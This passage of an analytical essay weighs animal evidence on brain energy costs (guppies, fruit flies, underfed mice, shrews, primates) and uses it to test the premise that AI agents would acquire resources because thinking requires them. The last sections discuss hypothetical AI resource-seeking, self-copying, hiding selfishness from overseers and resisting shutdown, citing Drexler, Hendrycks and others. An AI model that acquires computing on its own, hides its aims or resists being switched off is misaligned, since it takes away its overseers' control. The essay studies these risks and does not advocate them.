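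A more conventional version of the analysis gave a small positive estimate for lean tissue, so the direction of the effect depended on the method. The study also left out the gut because its movements blur the scans. Most of the women were well-fed students, so there may have been little competition for energy among their organs.

Organs that use a lot of energy are harder to support at high altitude, where the air is cold and thin. In *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*, Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues (2023) scanned 113 skulls from North American mice and two groups of African rodents. Relative to skull length, braincases were smaller at high elevations in the American mice and in one of the African groups. The other African group had only 11 skulls and showed no clear difference.

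Some of the American mice had grown up in a laboratory at sea level. Those with highland parents had the smallest braincases of all, so the difference is probably inherited. Selection in these mice seems to have favoured a smaller brain that needed less energy over getting the extra food for a larger one. However, braincase size is only an indirect measure of brain size, and the mice may have been short of oxygen as much as food. Average braincase size, adjusted for skull length, also did not differ between alpine and lowland species across the whole sample.

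### The human energy budget

Humans are the best example of a species that supports a large brain by taking in more energy. In 2016, Herman Pontzer and colleagues measured how much energy people and apes use in a day. Humans used between 400 and 820 kilocalories more than the other great apes, according to The Scientist's *Study: Faster Metabolism Boosted Human Brains*. This overturned the view, reported by Live Science as late as 2011, that humans and chimpanzees had the same metabolic rate. Aiello welcomed the result as the first proof that humans have a higher metabolic rate.

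The team measured energy use with doubly labelled water, which contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* explains that the hydrogen leaves the body only in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide. The difference shows how much carbon dioxide the body has produced, and so how much energy it has used. For their body size, humans use the most energy, followed by chimpanzees and bonobos, then gorillas, then orangutans.

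The increase is large enough to fuel the larger human brain. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so on the earlier estimate the extra tissue uses a little over 200 kilocalories a day. That is about half of the smallest gap that Pontzer's team found. The rest could support other human traits that need a lot of energy, such as larger babies and more frequent births.

Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021), in *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies*, compared how wild apes and two human populations get their energy. The human populations were the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, and the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia. The researchers recorded how long people worked and how much food they brought in, and used a portable breathing monitor to measure the energy used in tasks such as digging and chopping. For the apes, they estimated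 food intake from energy use, though observations of wild apes feeding gave a similar overall pattern.

Hadza men spent about 709 kilocalories a day getting food and Hadza women 474, compared with 152 to 293 for male apes and 76 to 168 for females. The researchers had expected humans to spend less than apes because they walk efficiently and have good tools. Humans got back roughly 5 to 16 kilocalories for each one they spent, no better than the apes' 8 to 16.

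Humans got much more food energy per hour than apes do. Apes spend seven or eight hours a day getting and eating food. In a wider sample of human societies, hunter-gatherers averaged 4.5 hours a day and brought in about 3,100 kilocalories, while small-scale farmers averaged 4.1 hours and brought in about 7,500. A male chimpanzee would have to forage for more than 14 hours a day to match the surplus of a 40-year-old Hadza man, who produces about twice as much energy as he uses.

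This is the closest the animal evidence comes to premise 5, because humans seem to have met their energy needs mainly by acquiring more. Using energy more efficiently also helped. A 50-kilogram man who walked as inefficiently as a chimpanzee does on two legs would use about 750 kilocalories to cover the 14 kilometres that Hadza men travel each day, instead of 270. But if he travelled only as far as a chimpanzee does, efficient walking would save him 80 kilocalories. Most of the benefit came from travelling further, much as needing less energy per digit gave the pi-computing agent more reason to acquire energy.

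The strategy is risky for someone living alone, because hunters often come home with nothing. Kraft and colleagues argue that it works only because people share food, store it and divide up the work. They also suggest that the surplus is useful mainly because it can feed children, mothers and other group members. Feeding them gives adults a reason to acquire food beyond the energy needs of their own brains.

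It is less clear how strictly feeding time limits brain size. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* argues that great apes can't eat enough raw food in a day to support both a huge body and a huge brain, and that our ancestors probably escaped this limit. It estimates that early humans would have needed more than nine hours a day to feed themselves on raw food. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* estimates only five or six hours.

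### Did brains push or did food permit?

Humans could have ended up with large brains and a large food supply in two ways. Larger brains may have come first and raised people's energy needs, so that selection favoured those who were better at getting food. Or people may have first gained a richer food supply for some other reason, which then allowed larger brains to spread. Only the first resembles the argument that AI agents would seek resources because thinking requires them.

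Among primates, relative brain size rises with diet quality, according to *Effects of brain evolution on human nutrition and metabolism* (2007). *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* found that larger brains for body size were associated with eating more fruit, although the correlation of about 0.4 leaves most of the variation unexplained. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* reports that among land carnivorans, the group that includes cats, dogs and bears, flesh-eaters have the largest relative brains and insect-eaters the smallest. These patterns could arise because cleverer animals are better at finding fruit or catching prey, or because animals that already eat well can support larger brains.

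Both could be true at once, since a slightly larger brain might help an animal find better food, which could then support a still larger brain. Van Schaik and colleagues note that most methods for comparing species can't account for this kind of loop, because they assume that causes run in one direction, from food or parental care to brain size. Martin and Isler, in *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution*, add that a correlation between two traits shows a causal link only after several tests have ruled out other explanations involving traits connected with both.

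The fossil record is too coarse to show which came first, hunting and gathering or larger brains. Kraft and colleagues place the start of hunting and gathering about 2.5 million years ago, roughly when brains began to enlarge. Guts and daily food intake also leave much less trace than brain size, which skulls preserve.

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) worked out what brain size would evolve under different challenges by modeling the energy a growing brain needs, rather than relying on correlations. Such a model can rule out inconsistent evolutionary histories, but its results depend on assumptions about the benefits of a larger brain.

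Some evidence favours the view that food permits large brains. Isler and van Schaik (2014) argue in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that if better thinking is useful to almost every primate, differences in its usefulness can't explain much of the variation in brain size. Differences in how much energy a species can supply to its brain may explain most of it. Social carnivores, for instance, face mental demands similar to those of monkeys and apes but have brains of a different size.

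The bird study also supports this. Once parental provisioning was taken into account, group size and lasting social bonds explained almost none of the remaining variation in brain size. Behaviour that directly affected the energy budget, such as long-distance migration, still explained some of it. Isler's account of human evolution also starts with the energy supply. In that account, as reported by Medical Xpress (2011), early humans relied on good food all year round, such as tubers or meat, and on efficient walking and shared child care.

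This fits fairly well with premise 2, which assumes that more thinking would help most species. It gives less support to premise 5. If needing energy reliably led species to acquire more of it, we would expect many more species to have large brains.

### The species that could not pay

Even a perfect survey of living species would not show which lineages had brains that outgrew their food supply, because those lineages would have died out or returned to smaller brains. Every large-brained species alive today must have found enough energy, whether or not its brain helped find it.

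An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 1,000 lineages, half with large brains and half with small ones, and half of each group has a rich food supply purely by luck. Brain size and food supply are then uncorrelated. Now suppose the 250 lineages with large brains and poor food die out. Every surviving large-brained lineage has rich food, compared with only half of the small-brained ones. A biologist who studied the 750 survivors would find a strong correlation between brain size and food supply, even though large brains had never led any animal to look for more food.

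The same thing happens with shops on an expensive street. Those still open after ten years all have high sales, but we shouldn't conclude that high rent makes a shop sell more without knowing how many shops closed.

Large brains help animals survive, which makes it harder to account for the species that went extinct. Van Schaik and colleagues cite evidence that larger-brained birds and primates have more stable populations, and that larger-brained mammals, birds and reptiles do better when people introduce them to new places. A large brain may therefore save some lineages from the energy shortage it helps to cause. Fossils record some extinctions, but they seldom show whether a species ran out of energy or died out for another reason. A breeding experiment avoids much of this difficulty, because the experimenter can control the food supply and count the animals that fail to survive or reproduce.

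## Animal experiments on costlier brains and scarcer food

A team led by Alexander Kotrschal and Niclas Kolm ran a breeding experiment of this kind on guppies, small freshwater fish from Trinidad. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the team let each pair breed first and then decided which offspring to keep. They started with three populations of 75 pairs. In each population, they bred one line from the parents with the largest brains for their body length and another from the parents with the smallest.

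After two generations, brains were 9 per cent larger in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained ones, though the fish were no bigger. By the fifth generation, the gap was about 15 per cent and the number of neurons differed by about 12 per cent, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*.

In the team's first results, published in 2013, large-brained females did better than small-brained ones at a learning task. Large-brained fish also had smaller guts (8 per cent smaller in females and 20 per cent in males) and produced fewer offspring. These guppies seem to have met the energy needs of a larger brain by using less energy for other things, which is one of the options in the expensive brain framework.

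It is less certain that the larger brains improved learning. The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed the learning result, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues later found, in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (2014), that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males. But in a test of 96 females from the seventh generation, brain size did not predict how the fish learned when the rewarded choice kept switching. This dispute matters more for premise 2 than for the energy question, since a larger brain needs energy whether or not it learns better.

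### Did large-brained guppies eat more?

A fish with a larger brain and a smaller gut could get the extra energy it needs by eating more or by absorbing more from the same food. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) tested both possibilities in guppies in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency, and juvenile growth*. The experiment bears directly on the argument from the cost of thinking, because breeding had made the brain use more energy while the fish lived in the same conditions. If that extra energy use leads an animal to seek more food, large-brained guppies should eat more when food is plentiful.

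The researchers put 120 adult guppies in 12 tanks. Once a day for ten days, they offered more pellets than the fish would eat and counted the leftovers half an hour later. Large-brained females ate 46.7 pellets each on average and small-brained females 37.4, while males of both kinds ate about three. Across both sexes, the effect of brain size was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Large-brained fish did not digest food more efficiently either, although the team had only 12 measurements of digestion because guppies produce so little faeces.

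The feeding result is too imprecise to rule out much. The averages for females have standard errors of 7.3 pellets, so large-brained females could plausibly have eaten from about 30 per cent less to 80 per cent more than small-brained ones. The increase they needed was probably too small to detect with twelve tanks. If a guppy's brain uses a tenth of its energy, a brain 14 per cent larger would raise the fish's total needs by 1.4 per cent, or about half a pellet per meal, and the smaller gut might offset even that.

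The clearest result came from the young fish. Kotrschal and colleagues raised 72 newborn guppies in separate tanks, and the large-brained females grew more slowly over the first ten weeks. They estimated that this would delay breeding by about a week. Males showed no such difference, and the surviving large- and small-brained fish were about the same size after two years. Slower growth is another way to use less energy on everything besides the brain, but these fish received a fixed amount of food, so they could not have eaten more to keep up.

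In the wild, a large-brained guppy might choose richer food or search for longer, but counting the identical pellets it eats in a few minutes would not detect either. It might also have more time to feed because it avoids predators better. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained females survived 13.5 per cent better than small-brained females in a semi-natural enclosure with predators, but found no such benefit for males. The guppies were also bred for brain size for three generations and fed regularly, so natural selection had little opportunity to favour a bigger appetite.

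The guppy experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes premise 5. It shows that an animal can sustain a somewhat larger brain by growing more slowly and having fewer young, but it could not have detected a small increase in eating.

### Mice bred for a faster metabolism

Leslie Aiello, who co-wrote the expensive-tissue hypothesis, told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the guppy result to other species and wanted to see similar research on mammals such as mice. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* (Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar experiment on mice, but they came from lines bred for metabolic rate, not brain size. The team compared mice bred for high or low resting metabolic rate with unselected mice and with mice bred for high energy use during exertion.

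The high-metabolism mice had larger guts, livers, hearts and kidneys than the others, but their brains were no larger. They still learned more quickly where to find sugar water and to avoid a bitter solution, in cages that recorded which drinking bottles each mouse tried to open. They were no more active than the other mice and drank no more of the sugar water, so activity or appetite for sugar would not explain the difference. In slices of their brains, connections between neurons also strengthened more after stimulation, and this kind of strengthening contributes to learning.

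The breeders selected the high-metabolism mice for energy use, and better learning came with it. So although these mice take in more energy and learn better, they are not an example of the acquiring response. The experiment shows how a larger energy budget affects thinking, and doesn't test premise 5, which concerns what happens to the energy budget when thinking requires more energy. Goncerzewicz and colleagues suggest that in mammals selection first favoured a higher energy intake, which then supported better learning. That fits better with the view that food permits large brains than with the view that large brains push animals to find food.

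The experiment also had only one high-metabolism line and one low-metabolism line, so some differences between them could be accidents of breeding. But the team found that the difference in how connections strengthened was far larger than expected from chance changes over the generations.

### What learning costs a fruit fly

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki used fruit flies to measure separately the burden of maintaining an ability to learn and the burden of using it. They bred populations of flies that were better at learning, and reported in 2003 that the larvae of these flies did worse than ordinary larvae when competing for scarce food. The larvae did worse whether or not they used their ability, so the burden came from maintaining it.

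In 2005 they reported that learning itself made starving flies die sooner. They trained ordinary flies to associate a smell with an electric shock and then took away their food. According to *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, flies that had learned the association died about 20 per cent sooner than starved flies that had not.

Scarce food can also make a population worse at learning over many generations. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (Kolss and Kawecki, 2008) studied flies that had evolved on poor food. According to *Constitutive and Operational Variation of Learning in Foraging Predatory Mites*, these flies survived better on that food and developed faster, but learned less well. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found a similar trade-off between learning and lifespan, with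 long-lived flies almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young.

The populations on poor food are a good test of which response natural selection favours under a long shortage, and in them it favoured thinking less. But these flies lived in containers, where thinking more could not lead them to better food. It may help flies more outside the laboratory. Zrelec, Zini and colleagues (2013), in *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, released flies in a large greenhouse and found that they used what they had learned about taste to choose between food smells.

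### Fed flies eat more and starved flies remember less

Flies with plenty of food eat more after learning that uses a lot of energy. Plaçais, de Tredern and colleagues (2017), in *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body*, gave flies several lessons pairing a smell with a shock, with rests in between. This schedule produces long-term memory, which requires new proteins. Afterwards, the flies consumed twice as much sugar solution as flies that had received the smells and shocks separately. Lessons without rests, which produce a kind of memory that takes less energy, did not increase consumption.

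The extra eating lasted about four hours. Thirst and exercise do not explain it, because the flies had free access to water and moved around no more than usual. The researchers then directly changed how much energy neurons used in the mushroom body, the fly's main memory centre. Untrained flies ate more sugar when these neurons used more energy and less sugar when they used less.

When researchers raised the energy use of neurons involved in memory, the animals ate more. This is the best experimental evidence in animals for the acquiring response.

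A later study complicates the earlier findings. In *Aversive learning hijacks a brain sugar sensor to consolidate memory*, Francés, Comyn and colleagues (2026) found that spaced lessons put certain sugar-sensing neurons in recently fed flies into the state they normally have in hungry flies. When the flies then eat sugar, these neurons trigger the release of a hormone that helps fix the memory. ESPCI Paris, the research institute where the team works, describes this as a brief "false hunger" and adds that flies kept from food at the right moment form long-term memories less well.

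The extra sugar therefore both replenishes the fly's energy and acts as a signal that completes the memory. Natural selection may have favored this system because forming a memory without food at hand is dangerous, but the experiments do not show that. Learning switches on a drive, in the everyday sense of the word, so the fly does not need to work out that its brain will require fuel.

Plaçais and Preat (2013), in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, gave the same kind of spaced lessons to flies that had gone without food for 21 hours. The flies still remembered the shock a day later, but they used the kind of memory that takes less energy. A drug that blocks protein production impaired memory in fed flies but not in starved ones, which shows that the starved flies had not formed the kind that takes more energy.

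The researchers could switch the energy-intensive memory back on by briefly activating a few pairs of neurons during the rests. Starved flies treated this way died about 30 per cent sooner. Activating the neurons did not shorten the flies' lives when there were no lessons or when the smells and shocks came separately, so the earlier deaths came from forming the memory.

Starved flies cut back on thinking that does not bring in energy, but they still form long-term memories of food, even though these take a lot of energy. One lesson is enough, whereas a long-term memory of a shock takes several. Plaçais and Preat suggest that a fly that has just found food will gain far more energy than it needs to remember the place. *Octopamine integrates the status of internal energy supply* reports that flies form longer-lasting food memories after longer starvation, which could lead them to eat more.

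Other results show that the switch is not simple. In a study published alongside Plaçais and Preat's, Hirano and colleagues found that fasting can help flies form long-term memories, and the two teams agreed that hunger changes which memories flies prioritise, according to National Geographic. Starved flies can also use a different fuel. In *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory under starvation*, Silva, Mantha and colleagues (2022) found that neighbouring cells supply the flies' memory neurons with ketone bodies, which also feed the brains of starving mammals.

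Together, the fly experiments suggest that whether thinking leads to acquiring resources depends on how easy they are to acquire. Flies eat more when sugar solution is a short walk away, but economise when none is available. Premise 5 of the argument therefore holds for flies with food nearby and fails for flies without it, although both have the same kind of brain and the same lesson to learn.

### Hungry mice see less precisely

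Mammals protect their brains in a famine. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, however, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) found that the brain's energy needs are more flexible than van Schaik and colleagues suggested when they described them as nearly constant. Padamsey's team fed male mice less for two to three weeks, until the mice weighed 15 per cent less than normal, and then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the mice watched films of natural scenes. The mice ate their fill before each recording, so the results reflect a long shortage rather than momentary hunger.

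The currents that excite these neurons were 29 per cent weaker in the underfed mice, and the neurons used 29 per cent less energy to sustain them. Such currents account for about 57 per cent of the energy that this kind of brain tissue uses for electrical signalling, so the neurons saved about a sixth of that energy. The neurons compensated by becoming easier to trigger, and fired as often as before.

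The neurons also became less precise. A neuron in this part of the brain responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and in the underfed mice the range of angles it responded to was 32 per cent wider. The researchers could still tell from the neurons' activity whether a mouse was looking at the outdoors or at its home cage, but they were worse at telling apart similar scenes from the same place. In a water maze where a striped pattern marked the way out, underfed mice did as well as the others when the wrong pattern's angle differed from the right one's by 10 degrees, but worse when it differed by 7.5 degrees.

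This is an efficient way to think less. The mice could no longer make very fine distinctions but could still make coarse ones, as we would expect if the last bit of precision takes a lot of energy and rarely changes what a mouse does.

The mice's levels of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, had fallen. When the researchers gave them leptin for ten days, their visual precision returned to normal. So the cortex had apparently reduced precision in response to a signal of low reserves, and not simply because it had run out of energy.

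Food restriction seemed to affect the visual cortex less in female mice than in males. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, had to cut females' food by 39 per cent to produce the weight loss that a 27 per cent cut produced in males. Energy use in the visual cortex fell by 12 per cent in females and 24 per cent in males by the same measure, and the selectivity of neurons fell by 13 per cent in females and 27 per cent in males. Neither change in females was statistically significant, although the study could have missed a small effect. Female mice tend to lose muscle and bone and suspend reproduction when food is scarce, so they may protect their vision by using less energy elsewhere.

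The experiments show how animals save energy when they can't get more food, because the experimenters controlled how much the mice and flies were fed. They can't show that a mouse would accept poorer vision rather than look for another meal, and most hungry animals do look for food.

### Shrinking shrews and the sea squirt's brain

Common shrews shrink their brains in winter, which reduces the energy needed to maintain them. They do not hibernate, and they have to eat every few hours all winter. Javier Lázaro, Dina Dechmann and colleagues reported in 2018 that the brains of shrews in southern Germany were about 21 per cent lighter in winter than in the previous summer, and grew by about 17 per cent in spring. In a test of spatial learning, winter shrews travelled further to find food than summer or spring shrews did.

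The shrews seem to save energy by thinking less for a season and then regaining much of what they lost. Saving energy on the brain may not be the main reason they shrink, since the skull and several other organs shrink too, and a smaller body needs less food overall. But the shrews get somewhat worse at finding food in the season when it is hardest to find, so the saved energy presumably helps them more than the lost skill would.

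The sea squirt is a more famous but worse example. Bostrom cites the popular story that its swimming larva settles on a rock and eats the brain it no longer needs. This is partly true. The larva looks like a tadpole and has a simple brain, with fewer than 200 neurons in its central nervous system in the best-studied species. After it attaches to a surface, it absorbs its tail, and most of its larval neurons die.

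But the sea squirt then builds a new nervous system, replacing a brain for swimming with one for filtering food. The adult has a nerve centre between the two openings through which it pumps water, and uses it to control its muscles and close up when something touches it. The replacement is a normal stage of development that happens whether or not food is short, and the larva of that species does not feed until it has settled. The sea squirt illustrates that an animal may lose parts it no longer needs, but it is poor evidence that an animal will choose to think less when its energy needs are high.

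### The cognitive buffer hypothesis

Shrews survive the winter with smaller brains, but a larger brain might help an animal avoid the shortage. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which the ecologist Daniel Sol set out in a 2009 book chapter, large brains help animals cope with changes in their surroundings by adjusting their behaviour. A monkey with a large brain needs more energy, but it might keep its food supply steadier by remembering which tree fruits late or learning to crack nuts when there is no fruit.

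Comparing primate species is a useful test because some have food available all year and others go through long lean seasons. Species in seasonal places should have smaller brains if lean seasons mainly limit the energy available for the brain, and larger ones if lean seasons mainly favor cleverer animals.

In a 2010 study, Janneke van Woerden, van Schaik and Isler compared lemur and loris species by how much the food supply in their habitats varied over the year and how much their diets varied. Species whose diets varied more had smaller brains for their size. The researchers found only weak evidence, and only in lemurs, that large-brained species kept their diets steadier than the food supply in their habitats would suggest.

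In 2012, the same team found stronger evidence for a buffer among the monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia. Species whose energy intake varied more over the year again had smaller brains. But large-brained species had a steadier intake than expected given the seasons in their habitats, so they seem to find food that other species miss.

Both effects can therefore operate in the same group of animals. Lean seasons limit brain size, and some large-brained species escape part of that limit by being good at finding food. This supports the acquiring response, and the evidence comes from wild animals that had to find their own food, unlike the guppies and the underfed mice. But the comparison covers only living species, so it leaves out any large-brained primates that failed to find enough food and died out.

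The buffer also depends mostly on what a brain can do, and much less on how much energy it uses. A monkey that could think without using any energy would still need to feed the rest of its body through the dry season and benefit from remembering the late-fruiting tree. The brain's energy use makes the shortage somewhat worse, adding to the monkey's existing reason to find food.

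## Whether the animal pattern carries over to AI systems

Adult animals use their own resources to think and can affect their supply, as premise 4 requires. An animal that can't feed its brain dies. An AI model's operator pays for its electricity, and if the operator stops paying, the model remains stored as a file. This difference and a few related ones largely determine how far the animal evidence applies to AI.

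### Brains and AI models compared

| | Animal brain | AI model run by a company |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep or running cost | Mostly upkeep | Mostly running cost, apart from the hardware |
| Pausing | Lasting damage within minutes | No damage, even after years |
| Copying | Parents have to grow and feed a new brain | Someone copies a file and finds hardware to run it |
| Who pays | The animal, or its parents while it is young | The operator and its customers |
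| What selection acts on | Whole animals that survive and breed | Parameters, designs and training methods that work well |

An AI model that nobody is using needs no electricity, because its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can be stored on an unplugged disk. When people use AI models, electricity use closely tracks how much work the models are doing. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the load on AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. The brain's energy use is much steadier, even in the underfed mice.

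The hardware has a high upkeep cost. Even idle chips lose value as better ones come out, and the building needs cooling and repairs. This gives the owner of a data centre a reason to keep the chips busy and to find money for new ones. The model running on them has no such reason unless its goal depends on the owner's finances.

An AI agent that can pause also avoids the emergency that a hungry animal faces. But a paused agent makes no progress, which matters if it has a deadline, and it can't restart itself. If it has no reason to expect that anyone will restart it, a pause is as bad for its goal as a permanent shutdown.

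Copying affects an agent's need for resources in two ways. If a second copy is pursuing the same goal, losing the first does little harm, so the agent has less reason to protect any one copy's supply. But an agent that can divide its work among copies could use a thousand times as much computing power as soon as it became available, whereas no animal could increase its use of food that much so quickly.

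An AI model's operator supplies its computing power, so in this respect the model is more like a nestling than an adult bird. A nestling can't find food, but it can beg, and the parent decides how much to bring. Similarly, a model with a goal of its own might get more computing power by impressing its operator.

An operator can also make computing scarce for a model by giving it a fixed allowance for a task. The model then has to budget, like a chess program with a clock, but it can't increase the allowance unless it has access to the account or can persuade someone who does.

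### Companies already acquire resources for thinking

Companies satisfy premise 4 even though their models mostly don't. The companies pay for the computing and can buy more of it, and they have been doing so. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, which is more than global investment in oil and natural gas production. The IEA expected their spending to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026, to at least $700 billion.

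Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. That would power around 3.7 billion human brains at about 15 watts each, though much of it went to ordinary computing. Data centres' electricity use rose 17 per cent that year, while total electricity use worldwide rose 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. At data centres built mainly for AI, it rose 50 per cent.

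In an updated projection, the IEA expected data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours for that year under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that natural gas is expected to supply around 60 per cent of the electricity for US data centres by 2030.

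These companies have also economised. In recent years, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by a factor of at least ten each year. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But video generation, long reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, and people are using AI for more of them.

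As a rough illustration, if each task took a tenth of the energy and total energy use rose by half, AI data centres would be doing fifteen times as much work. Companies have responded to thinking that uses less energy as the agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible does.

Some companies have also started to supply their own power for computing, which is what the theorem prover in Minsky's speculation would use a power station for. Because connections to the grid are slow, US developers are planning gas plants beside their data centres. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of these plants could be running by 2030, mostly in the United States. Developers have to build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre needs to make the supply reliable.

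This is good evidence for premise 5 in the case of companies, which have both economised on resources and acquired more of them. But companies buy computing power because they expect customers to pay for the results, as well as because thinking uses it. The IEA notes that the pace of building will depend on whether investors expect a good return. The evidence also doesn't show what the models would do, since people decided to buy the chips and build the power stations.

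### Drexler on selection for usefulness

Models might still acquire resources themselves if their development gave them a tendency to do so. In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) argues that development doesn't create this tendency by default. He thinks people expect AI to compete for resources because every intelligence they know of came from biological evolution. Animals that failed to keep themselves alive left no descendants, so all of an animal's abilities had to serve survival and reproduction.

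AI developers instead select parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, designs that learn efficiently, and training methods that reliably produce useful systems. None of these criteria rewards a system for staying in operation or obtaining resources for its own use. According to Drexler, the usual result is a system that applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task.

He adds that much of what an organism must do is optional for an AI system. People can copy the system, so it doesn't have to reproduce, and they can update it, so it doesn't have to repair itself. It also doesn't have to exist when no one needs it. Even a system that builds up knowledge over time doesn't need a lasting self. For example, each robot in a fleet could receive updates based on what all of them have learned, without any one robot having to survive.

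Drexler compares AI development to breeding domestic animals. Dairy cattle produce far more milk than their wild ancestors did but depend on people to look after them. A cow that gives more milk also needs more feed, which the farmer supplies. Breeding for milk has therefore raised the animal's energy needs without making it better at finding food. AI models could similarly come to need more resources without getting better at acquiring them, with companies acquiring the resources instead.

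Drexler accepts that instrumental convergence follows for systems that act on final goals. He objects that many writers drop this condition and apply the thesis to anything intelligent. He also describes several ways systems could come to behave as if they wanted to survive or gain resources. Language models learn from text by people who want power and money, and may imitate them in some situations. Reinforcement learning or deliberate design could also produce such behaviour. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers can change.

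Selection for usefulness protects less against resource-seeking than this suggests if extra resources help with the task. In Arbital's example, training could strengthen a coding agent's habit of starting extra processes on other machines, even though nobody rewarded it for surviving or owning anything. Developers can prevent this if they remember to penalize resource use during training, as De Sabbata and colleagues did for reasoning.

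Drexler also argues that his opponents have the harder case to prove, because they need dangerous autonomy to emerge in every sufficiently capable AI, while he needs only some designs that avoid it. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the danger is inevitable, but the pursuit claim is about *most* capable agents, so a few safe designs wouldn't refute it. It also matters which designs people build.

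### Domestication and going feral

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems would undergo natural selection, which would make them selfish and eager for resources. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that this depends on who does the selecting.

In its minimal sense, natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that some kinds leave more copies than others, and that the copies inherit the differences. AI systems may well meet these conditions, but dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs obedient and gentle by killing aggressive ones or refusing to breed from them. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when no one with foresight is choosing which ones breed.

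An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test AI models are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Developers also borrow ideas from each other's systems and redesign their own from scratch, whereas blind selection mostly works through small changes passed from parent to offspring.

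Boudry and Friederich point out that something domesticated can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Hendrycks expected competition between companies to favour deceptive and power-seeking systems, whatever the developers wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition made flying safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators set standards. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its inner workings are obscure, but they note that breeders could select for tameness without knowing anything about DNA.

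An operator who pays for a model's computing has a good reason to select against waste. The operator is likely to notice a model that runs up a large electricity bill, as a farmer would notice a cow that ate twice as much as the others but gave no more milk. The operator is less likely to notice a model that uses someone else's computers.

A clever enough system might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that the system would have to be selfish already to have a reason to hide it, so the hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. Instrumental convergence could explain it, because an agent with almost any final goal might have a reason to protect its resources and to hide that it is doing so. Boudry and Friederich mention this argument but set it aside as outside the scope of their paper. Their case is therefore strong against Hendrycks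 but doesn't address the argument that AI agents will seek resources because thinking uses them.

They also agree with Hendrycks about one possible future. Domestic animals go feral when they escape and start to choose their own mates. AI systems would go feral if they began to copy themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. If their copies also varied, blind selection could then produce systems that aggressively resist being switched off. This might not last, because intelligent systems could decide to plan their own development instead.

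Boudry later wrote in *What Does AI Want?* that the word "goal" covers two different things, the fixed drives that animals keep in every situation and the narrow, context-dependent targets of AI systems. He says current systems would sit idle forever if nobody asked them anything. That description fits a chatbot between questions, but it fits less well for an agent in the middle of a long task, which can use a great deal of computing before it needs another instruction.

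### Resource-seeking as a product of selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) defends nearly the opposite view to Drexler's. It responds to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make an agent kind. But it argues that we shouldn't expect a system that reflects on itself and keeps improving to stay devoted to a goal as narrow as making paperclips.

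The argument, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, is that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals lead directly to more intelligence and more options should have an advantage. On this view, resource acquisition and self-preservation are "what agency becomes under selection", and no longer just useful steps toward some other goal.

One argument is that pursuing a narrow goal uses up computing power. As a paperclip maximiser learned more physics, it would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip under its new understanding. It would also have to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that only wanted more capability would avoid this work and might outcompete it.

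Animals offer some support for the idea that selection turns means into ends, since hunger makes them seek food for its own sake. If AI systems came to value resources in this way, the earlier limits on how much to acquire would no longer apply. An agent choosing a printer soon has enough computing power for the task, but it would keep wanting more without limit if it valued computing power for its own sake.

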